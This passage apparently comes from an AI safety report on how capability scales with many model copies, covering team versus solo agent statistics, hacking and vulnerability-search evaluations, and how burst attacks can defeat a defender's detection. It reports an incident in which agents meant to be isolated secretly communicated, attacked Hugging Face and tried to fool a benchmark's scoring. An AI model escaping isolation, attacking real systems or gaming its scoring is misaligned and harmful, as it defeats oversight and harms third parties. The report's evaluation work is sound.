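The square root comes from the normal distribution's upper tail. The best of N runs tends to lie near the level that one run in N exceeds. The chance that a run scores more than u standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−u²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N).

A run can be one agent or a whole team. A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of size k, whose expected best is

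μ_k + σ_k√(2 ln(B/k)).

If the whole budget goes to one team, k equals B and the second term disappears. A single large team therefore scores only its own average, however much its results vary. Separate agents benefit most from variation but start from a low mean. Small teams have a higher mean but fewer tries.

The browser exploit, with its 16-milestone scale, shows the trade-off. The square-root formula overestimates the expected maximum of N normal draws at these sample sizes, so the table also gives the result using the exact value, which is 2.51 standard deviations for N = 100 and 1.54 for N = 10.

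| | 100 separate agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one run | 3.75 | 5.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Number of runs (N) | 100 | 10 |
| Square-root formula | 3.75 + 0.75 × 3.03 = 6.03 | 5.40 + 0.92 × 2.15 = 7.37 |
| Exact maximum | 3.75 + 0.75 × 2.51 = 5.63 | 5.40 + 0.92 × 1.54 = 6.82 |
| Measured | 6.00 | 7.00 |

Cutting the number of runs from 100 to ten lowers the expected best score by about 0.97 standard deviations, or 0.73 milestones given the spread of the agents' scores. Teamwork raises the mean by 1.65 milestones, which more than offsets that loss. The exact calculation predicts a 21% lead for the teams, and the measured lead was 17%. The teams' measured figure depends almost entirely on the best run in a very small pool.

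As the budget grows, teams need a smaller advantage over single agents to break even. If both have the same spread, a team of ten needs a mean 1.30 standard deviations above a single agent's at a budget of 20 agents, but only 0.97 at 100 and 0.73 at 1,000. So separate agents can do better in a test with a small budget, even on a task where teams would do better with a large budget.

The model correctly predicts which option wins on 9 of the 12 tasks, but its estimate of the gain can be far off. On ad placement, it predicted that teams would do 28% worse, and they did 0.7% better. On the attention-layer code, it predicted a gain of 0.8%, and the gain was 39.8%. Both errors arise because the scores aren't normally distributed. Many ad-placement runs failed badly, which widened the measured spread, so the formula predicted equally extreme successes. On the attention-layer code, solo scores clustered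 just below 12, and a normal distribution doesn't account for such a barrier. On nine tasks, no agent reached the best score the model predicted for 100 agents.

The model underestimated the teams' gain on nine of the tasks, so a tester who relied on it would more often understate what teams can do than overstate it. It also requires the mean and spread of actual team runs, which solo runs can't supply. Predictions for budgets far beyond those tested would depend even more on the upper tail, which the model gets wrong.

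The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models. The much stronger GPT-5.6-sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so repeating it added little. Eight teams of the 27-billion-parameter model scored 52.0 on the formal proof, while five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9 for the same price. At that price, the weaker model's teams scored higher on four of the eight tasks compared.

### Teams of a hundred to a thousand

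Much larger teams can still do better if the work is big enough. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6-sol rebuild software. The copies received a compiled program they could run but not read, and had 6 hours, without internet access, to write new code that behaved the same way. Their score was the share of hidden tests the new code passed. The programs were the five hardest of the 200 in the ProgramBench benchmark, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc.

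No agent was in charge. Each agent announced the piece it was taking, wrote and checked the code, merged it into a common codebase and chose another piece. A shared board held short notes on confirmed facts and failed ideas so that other agents didn't have to repeat the same work.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
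| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.06% |

*Avalon-M1* gives 100 agents as the largest fixed team in a reported test, but that figure is out of date because the pandoc run had ten times as many. For a claim about 10,000 copies, the run lowers the extrapolation ratio from 100 to about 10, though only for similar tasks.

Total computing grew almost as fast as the team. The agents started one by one, and on the published schedule the last of the 1,024 began about an hour and three-quarters after the first. On that schedule, the full team used roughly 4,800 agent-hours, compared with 700 for the team of 128 and 6 for the single agent. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents took about seven times as much agent time and raised pandoc's score by 4.1 percentage points. The score rose by an average of 2.4 points per doubling of the team up to 128 agents, and by 1.4 points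 per doubling after that.

Zhan and colleagues report no repeat runs and no error bars, so small differences, such as the 1.4 points between one agent and eight, could be chance. They also did not run 128 agents separately and keep the best program for comparison, so the results show that a larger organization with a larger budget did better, but not how much of the improvement came from sharing work.

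A team's score can also rise without its chance of finishing the task rising. Even 1,024 agents produced a version of pandoc that failed 45% of the tests. Such a team might still have a success rate of zero on a pass-or-fail evaluation, which would miss the progress from 34% to 55% of tests passed.

Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour. A team of 32 took an hour, a team of eight took an hour and a half, and a single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. If an attacker has to act before a defender repairs a weakness, this speed could matter more than the final score.

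A second effort of similar size shows that a thousand agents can finish a hard task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of an early version of that model wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database, and added checked proofs to a common codebase.

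This demonstrates that such a team can work, but comparing it with an earlier run doesn't isolate the effect of team size. In September 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to produce a proof and used three times as many output tokens. Those agents ran a different model on a specialized platform, with a researcher directing them. The later team also started with 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) from the earlier work. Any of these differences could have affected the time.

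Martin also reports a practical problem that could be mistaken for a limit on teamwork. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved the problem. If a tester had recorded the failed runs as low scores, performance would have appeared to peak below 100 agents because of the shared machine's limits rather than the model's.

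### When a team does worse than one agent

In the experiments described so far, adding agents also added computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each arrangement of agents the same average total of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, whether one agent used them all or several divided them. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with up to four agents in the main experiments. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the newest.

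The table shows how success changes, relative to one agent, in two of the four multi-agent arrangements. In the centralized one, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In the other, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.

| Benchmark | One agent's success | Centralized team | Separate agents, outputs joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
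| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and large losses. The largest loss, 70%, came from agents that never communicated, so it isn't evidence about teams as defined here. It also doesn't contradict the rule that separate copies with a perfect verifier can only gain, because nothing in that arrangement picked out the correct output. The worst result for agents that did communicate was the centralized team's loss of 50.3%. The software and command-line figures are less certain than the rest because each setting had only 20 tasks.

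Coordination overhead is the work agents do to deal with one another. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 26.1 for a team that debated, 27.7 for a centralized team, and 44.3 for a hybrid team, which had an orchestrator but also let members message each other directly. With 4,800 tokens in total, the hybrid had about 110 tokens per turn, while the single agent had about 670.

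Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as the number of agents to the power 1.7. Their formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, and they conclude that too little of the budget is left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. This depends on the budget being fixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each added agent had its own 12 hours, and ten agents did better than two or three on several tasks.

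Sharing can also spread mistakes when one agent builds on another's wrong result. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when nobody checked the agents' outputs, and by 4.4 with a central orchestrator. These factors estimate, from records of the runs, the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not how much more often a team failed. The average failure rate was 53.4% for one agent, 63.0% for the unchecked group and 53.7% for the centralized team. The error factor did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the arrangements.

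Gains from teamwork also tended to vanish when a single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents lowered the expected score once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. This is partly arithmetic, because an agent that succeeds more than 55% of the time can't improve by 80.8%. The rest is due to overhead, because a team has to exchange messages even when it has little to gain.

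The 45% figure is a rough guide. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet the debating team improved on that by 5.6%. On command-line tasks, the single agent was well below the threshold, yet the centralized team did much worse. The statistical support is also weak because there are only six benchmarks. When the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark, the relationship behind the threshold is only a tendency. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the term that still holds after this adjustment shows only that success is higher on tasks where one agent does well.

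Saturation is little reassurance about dangerous tasks, because inability arguments concern tasks that a single copy nearly always fails, and a team has the most room to improve on those tasks.

Other comparisons find that a team is often poor value. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same tools and answer format and a now-old model, GPT-4.1. At most one of the six beat the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.56 to 11.29 points. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) tested two recent models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a coding benchmark, with a lead agent that could create helpers. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort showed a statistically significant difference in score. For a customer, that is a reason to use one agent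 at a higher effort setting, but it matters less to an attacker who can afford both a team and higher effort.

### Collisions and stalled searches

When agents build one product together, they can interfere with one another's work. Suppose each of N agents edits one of 1,000 files at random. The expected number of pairs working on the same file is N(N − 1)/2,000, which is about 8 for 128 agents and about 520 for 1,024. Unless the agents divide the files in advance, having eight times as many agents leads to about 64 times as many of these pairs.

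A collision in code produces a merge conflict, meaning two incompatible changes to the same file. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, says agents in its own swarms constantly collide this way. To resolve a conflict, an agent has to stop and understand the other agent's work. In practice it tends to overwrite the other change or abandon its own, and either way the team loses work. Cursor now gives each conflict to a neutral agent whose only job is to combine the changes. It gives no figures on how the losses grow with team size.

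Zhan and colleagues' agents developed a similar arrangement without being told to. In the team of 1,024, some workers specialized in merging other agents' code, and an agent that had written code could ask several of them and give the work to the first to reply. Announcing a plan helps, but not always. In two groundwater runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, a third of the announcements named a setting that another agent had tried minutes earlier.

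Agents seem to coordinate more easily when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They still struggle to work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Conflicting goals also make coordination harder. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), several users each had a separate agent, and the agents shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. This result only partly applies to an attacker's copies, which would all serve one person.

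A team can also stall because its members have worked for too long. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent, four separate agents and a team of four on programming and optimization tasks, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the same total spending for each. Progress tended to level off in all three setups as the agents' records of past attempts grew. In a programming contest task, a typical edit by a team member shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the reasoning behind it from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

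Their remedy was to keep only the best solution and restart with fresh agents. To test it, they continued stalled runs, giving each agent 30 more proposals, either with or without its history.

| Arrangement | Gain when continuing | Gain after a fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The fresh starts also cost little more than half as much, because the agents no longer had to reread a long history. Each figure is an average of only three runs on one task, and the team's gain varied widely (a standard deviation of 6.9 points). The wider experiment supports this result, with 32 of 36 fresh starts across four tasks leading to a new best solution in the next round.

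Tan and colleagues got past the plateau without a new model or extra money, so a plateau in a safety test may reflect a limit of the session rather than of the model. If a team stops making progress on a dangerous task after 12 hours, the tester can conclude little until fresh agents have also tried to continue from the team's best partial result.

### What makes a curve rise, peak or fall

A simple calculation can produce all three shapes. Let one copy need one unit of time for a task. A share s of the work must happen in order, while N copies can divide the rest evenly. Each copy also adds a delay c for messages and conflicts. The total time is then

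s + (1 − s)/N + cN.

If c is zero, every added copy shortens the time, but never below s. If c is above zero, the time is shortest at about N = √((1 − s)/c), and adding copies beyond that increases it. If the divisible part is smaller than 2c, even a second copy increases the time.

With s at 10%, the best team size is about 95 copies if c is 0.01%, but only 30 if c is 0.1%. A team of ten would take 19% of a single copy's time in the first case and 20% in the second. This small difference is one reason why small tests are a poor guide to how much larger teams will perform.

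Whether agents can divide a task depends more on its content than on its difficulty. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, but the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. Rebuilding pandoc and proving 60 linked statements are much harder than crafting a wall in Minecraft, but they contain many pieces that agents can work on at the same time.

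Progress must also be easy to check. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a team's score was its best verified submission, so a bad idea wasted time but could not replace a good result. The Fermat team had a proof checker, and the pandoc team could compare its program with the original on any input. Checks like these let agents safely build on each other's work. A larger team that lacks them has more chances to adopt a mistake, and its final answer may be worse than a single agent's.

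Changing how copies share work can reverse a result even when the task and the model stay the same. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, and the workers did not communicate with one another. On three tasks, these managed teams did worse than both the forum teams and separate agents at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager, and every finding had to pass through it. The Fermat team also had a lead, but its 999 helpers could bypass it by exchanging notes through the database. A falling curve for one harness may therefore reflect a bottleneck that a different harness would remove.

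Finally, if success falls as agents are added under a fixed total budget, it may still rise when each agent has its own budget. Even then, a team may not use the same number of tokens as an equal number of agents working alone. Members of Wang and colleagues' teams used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as solo agents, depending on the task.

Dangerous tasks differ from one another on all of these points. A search for weaknesses in a large codebase is easy to divide, and exploits are easy to check, so larger teams are likely to keep helping. The steps of a long laboratory procedure must be done in order, and the results take weeks to check. Extra copies could still help with planning and troubleshooting, but they can't speed up biological steps such as cell growth.

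## What do tests and incidents show for dangerous tasks?

Most of the curves described so far come from harmless tasks such as maths, bug fixing and chip code. There is less evidence on dangerous tasks, and almost all of it concerns hacking, where testers can easily build practice targets and a program can check for success. Even there, few experiments vary the number of copies while holding everything else fixed. The browser exploit in Wang and colleagues' experiments is an exception, and repeated jailbreaks have well-measured curves that researchers have also tried to forecast. Most of the other evidence comes from work done for other purposes.

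### Repeated attempts at a known target

The simplest evidence comes from running one model many times against one target. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) gave each of four older models 100 runs against an identical, deliberately vulnerable server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. Ten copies of the weakest model would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, so a much larger population would add little on a target this easy. Claude's result partly reflects outages on Anthropic's servers, which cut short 39 of its runs. In an early draft of the paper, Erdem counted those runs as safety refusals.

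A few copies of a model can now also succeed against much harder targets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two simulated company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. At three in ten, ten independent copies would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. No model had completed the second network before, and the successful version was only a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of a model AISI had already tested.

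Population size matters more when the success rate is close to zero. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic summarized the model's success rate at developing exploits on its own as near 0%. If "several hundred" means 400, the rate is 0.5%, and 1,000 copies trying once each at that rate would almost certainly produce an exploit. But the attempts covered more than one vulnerability, so both successes may have come from an easy one, and the true rate on the others may be zero. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

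Repeated attempts at hacking exercises show the same diminishing returns as on other benchmarks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let an open model with 32 billion parameters make up to ten attempts at each exercise in three collections. More attempts raised the share of exercises solved considerably, but each additional attempt added less than the one before.

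Dividing the work among specialized agents can make success more reliable without making new tasks solvable. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5 three times on each of 30 web-hacking exercises. A single agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, while a group with a planner, an executor and an evaluator succeeded in 53, but both setups solved 19 exercises at least once. An attacker who can try several times can solve as many exercises with the single agent, so the group's advantage here shrinks as the number of tries grows. Three runs per exercise are too few to reveal tasks that either setup solves only once in a hundred tries.

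Agents can all miss the same vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on finding vulnerabilities in proposed code changes, a defensive task that requires much the same skill as an attacker's search. The top three agents together found about nine in ten, but all eight found only one more than the top four did. All eight missed 23, far more than expected if their errors were independent. Using a newer model helped more than adding agents. With the same harness, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

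Those agents used different models, and copies of one model may overlap even more. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents made two independent attempts to attack each mobile app under the same conditions. When both attempts succeeded, they almost always exploited the same vulnerability. This overlap is a drawback only if the attacker wants several different vulnerabilities.

### Searching for unknown vulnerabilities

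Nobody knows in advance how many vulnerabilities real software contains, so the useful measure is the number of new ones found. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs found one critical bug, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the critical bug cost under $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

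In these runs, the researchers pointed each copy at a different file, starting with the most promising, instead of making a thousand tries at one task. They did this to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. A large population spread out this way reaches diminishing returns later than one that repeats a single task, as long as there are still new places to search.

A broad search can also reveal abilities that a small sample would miss. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software. It gained complete control of the program's execution on ten targets. If those ten successes were scattered at random among the entry points, a tester who sampled 100 entry points would have seen no successes about 87% of the time.

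Anthropic has compared a coordinated search for software vulnerabilities with an independent one. In the coordinated search, 45 agents examined 15 open-source projects. They had the same instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. In the independent search, each agent examined an assigned part of the code. The results for Mythos Preview were as follows.

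| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens generated | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The group found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents with about four times the tokens, but most of its apparent efficiency came from searching more places. Roughly half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were limited to. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when only vulnerabilities in those directories are counted.

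Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the group did find more than half of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total, using a method ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping. If the group found 12/21, or 57%, of all the vulnerabilities in the core directories, its roughly 130 finds there imply a total of about 230. The true total is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to notice the same bugs, which inflates the overlap.

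That leaves plenty to find, which fits the group's roughly constant rate of discovery throughout the run. The experiment doesn't show how the rate depends on the number of agents, because Anthropic reports only one group size and the two searches differed in budget and territory as well as coordination.

The agents in this search didn't rely on one another's finds. Coordination was harder in a separate experiment where they did, in which Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together. The share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell as the groups grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents running those models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with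 a high completion rate. The effect of group size changed within a few model generations, so a decline measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents started together on an early version of the game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and it accepted 117. Copies in a large attack could similarly get in one another's way by choosing the same target or tool, unless the harness spread them out.

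### The exponential cost of new bugs

Security researchers studied the same question before AI agents could do this work. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software and watches for crashes, and adding machines speeds up the search. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time takes many more machines, and each additional bug may require doubling the number again.

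Both results follow from a simple model. Suppose one machine triggers a certain bug at an average rate of r per hour. Then N machines working for T hours find the bug with probability

1 − e^(−NTr).

The number of machines N and the time T appear only as a product, so doubling the machines halves the time needed to find any given set of bugs. The number of different bugs found is roughly the number whose rate r is above 1/(NT). If each tenfold range of rates contains the same number of bugs (for example, as many between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000), each tenfold increase in machines adds the same number of new bugs.

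Böhme and Falk simulated these larger numbers of machines by rescaling the timestamps of their recordings, so that 64 minutes on one machine stood for one minute on 64. They also assumed that every machine could immediately use any helpful input another had found, like a team that communicates perfectly and without overhead. Even for such a team, a linear increase in new bugs found required an exponential increase in machines.

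Anthropic's agents instead found bugs at a constant rate. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) ran an agent three times on each of several practice targets, and genuine finds again grew roughly in proportion to time. On one target, though, genuine finds leveled off late in a run while false reports kept increasing. The model predicts a constant rate at the start of a search, when most of the findable bugs remain. Fuzzers had already worked through much of this software, but AI agents find different bugs, including one in the video tool FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues say every fuzzer had missed for 16 years. The rate should fall as the agents use up the bugs they find easily, but neither experiment ran long enough to show how fast.

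The number of copies an attacker needs also depends on how many the defender has already run. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. AI agents may follow a similar law once defenders have searched with the same model, but an attacker with a newer model would again find new bugs easily at first.

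### Longer runs and what carries over to more copies

AISI has measured how success at hacking tasks grows with computing, although it gave the extra computing to single copies of a model rather than running more copies. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of tasks were solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

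One finding does carry over to large populations of copies. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions. The first of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Copies that each stop at 2.5 million tokens would presumably fail that task however many there were, unless they could divide it. A test of 10,000 such copies might record no successes and show only that the runs were too short.

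McFadyen and colleagues tested whether, for runs long enough to succeed, extra tokens help more in one run or in several. They split a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts. They left the hacking tasks out of this comparison. The scores below are averages over six models, and in the right-hand column, a success by any of the ten attempts counts.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
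|---|---|---|
| Research-level maths (FrontierMath) | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 0.501 | 0.784 |
| Software bugs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 0.657 | 0.720 |

Of the five benchmarks, the command-line tasks are probably the closest to hacking. Ten attempts at those tasks did better than one only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, and three of them did worse on the maths problems with ten short runs than with one long run. An attacker whose budget grows with the number of copies avoids this trade-off, because every copy can have a full-length run.

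At some point, starting a new copy may still help more than extending a run. Liu and colleagues found such a point in all four agent systems they tested, on four benchmarks. At small budgets, a longer session improved results faster than independent sessions did. Beyond a budget that varied with the system and the task, independent sessions improved them faster. To look for a similar point in hacking tasks, AISI suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls as runs get longer, then rises because some copies keep working after a fatal mistake. Once a run reaches the length where the cost per success is lowest, an attacker does better to stop a failing copy and start another.

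### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest group of agents known to have attacked a real target formed by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

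METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Its reason, which applies to teams in general, is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to help the others. A lone agent that does this loses its only chance, so only a group could run certain experiments.

It is less clear how much the group gained overall. By the end of the period METR examined, the agents had not found a general way to fool the benchmark's scoring, which was their main aim. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

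The incident can't show how capability changes with the number of agents, because there was only one group and its size changed from hour to hour. Measuring the effect of size would require giving groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same goal, several times each. The agents also ran on more than one model, and they weren't a random sample, since the first to join had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. The group's size was also partly a result of its success, because hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one had found an opening and another had confirmed it.

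The incident shows that whether copies stay independent depends on their environment as well as on the copies themselves. OpenAI set out to test separate agents, but some of them began working together. Results for independent copies apply to a deployment only while its copies stay independent, so a safety case that relies on those results needs evidence that the copies will do so.

### How a defender changes the curve

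AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and the institute cautions that its results may not carry over to defended systems. Detection changes both the height and the shape of the capability curve. AISI is adding active defenses to its tests, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organization RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders.

For an attacker who makes one attempt at a time and must stop at the first detection, Clymer and colleagues' formula caps the chance of success at p/(p + d), where d is the chance that an attempt is detected. The chance of success within n attempts shows how quickly the attacker approaches that cap:

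[p/(p + d)] × [1 − (1 − p − d)^n].

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the cap is 1/11, or about 9%. The attacker reaches half the cap after about 63 attempts and nine-tenths of it after about 210, after which more copies are nearly useless. But if a better model raises p to 0.01 and d stays the same, the cap rises to 50%.

The cap fails if many copies attack before the defender can react. Suppose the attacker launches b attempts at once, and an alarm comes too late to stop a success in the same burst. If the attacker repeats such bursts until one succeeds or is detected, the eventual chance of success is

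[1 − (1 − p)^b] / [1 − (1 − p − d)^b].

| Attempts launched at once | Eventual chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |

A small burst of copies barely helps an attacker, while a burst of several thousand makes detection almost irrelevant. In practice, even a very large burst may fail if an intruder needs a day inside a network to do damage and the defender responds within an hour. Copies that behave alike are also easier to stop, because a rule that recognizes one may block them all.

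The cap also applies to each target separately, so an attacker who doesn't care which company they attack can try another after being caught. If an attacker has a 9% chance of success at each of 30 targets, and the defenders don't warn one another, at least one attack succeeds about 94% of the time.

Some tasks give the defender nothing to detect. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that keep a record of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures, from those an attacker can reset or duplicate, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. An attacker can retry freely only on the second kind. For the first kind, they expect an attacker to prepare as far as possible on a replica and then try the real target once. Using copies for that preparation raises p without raising d.

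Attackers can also benefit from what earlier attempts leave on the target. RAND saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a system, which saved it time and money. Copies that never communicate may therefore still build on one another's work if the defender doesn't clean up between attempts, and p then rises over the campaign instead of staying constant.

### Biology and other tasks without quick feedback

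Nearly all the results above depend on knowing quickly whether an attempt has worked. AISI expects extra computing to help less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable, as it is in most of the work of developing a biological weapon. None of the hacking results apply directly to that work.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of feedback on harmless tasks by telling models, in half the runs, whether each submitted answer was correct. On the expert questions, the chance to resubmit raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without. On medical advice, it made no significant difference.

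Medical advice is the benchmark closest to biology here, though it involves no laboratory work and a language model grades the answers. Every model's score leveled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points. Without feedback, every run ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the plateau is due to the models' knowledge, the grader or the harness.

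Yet this was also the benchmark on which ten separate attempts beat one long run by the widest margin. A fresh copy apparently offers an answer that the first would not have reached by continuing. The extra attempts only help if someone can recognize the best of the ten. In the experiment, the grader did this using criteria written by doctors, which an attacker would not have. An early trial by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a language model can do part of this selection on some benchmarks.

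Discussion among the copies is an uncertain substitute. Anthropic gave each agent in a group of four some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The test used hiring and investment decisions, which are very different from biology, but a team working on an experimental problem would also have to notice when one member knew something decisive.

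For laboratory work, the number of real trials may matter more than the number of copies. Suppose an attacker can run 12 trials a year, and each proposal chosen for testing has probability q of working. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^12, which is 11% if q is 1% and 72% if q is 10%. Extra copies can't add trials, so they help only by raising q. Neither the hacking tests nor the medical benchmark measures how q changes as the number of copies grows.

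## What can tests on a few copies prove about many copies working alone?

If testers knew p, the chance that one copy succeeds at a task, they could use 1 − (1 − p)^N to calculate the chance that at least one of N independent copies succeeds. But they have only a record of successes and failures. Without assumptions about how p varies between tasks, that record usually proves little about groups with more copies than the number of attempts.

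### When every attempt fails

If all n attempts at a dangerous task fail, the success rate p could still be above zero, but large values are implausible. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Any higher rate would produce n failures less than 5% of the time. The bound works out to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a success.

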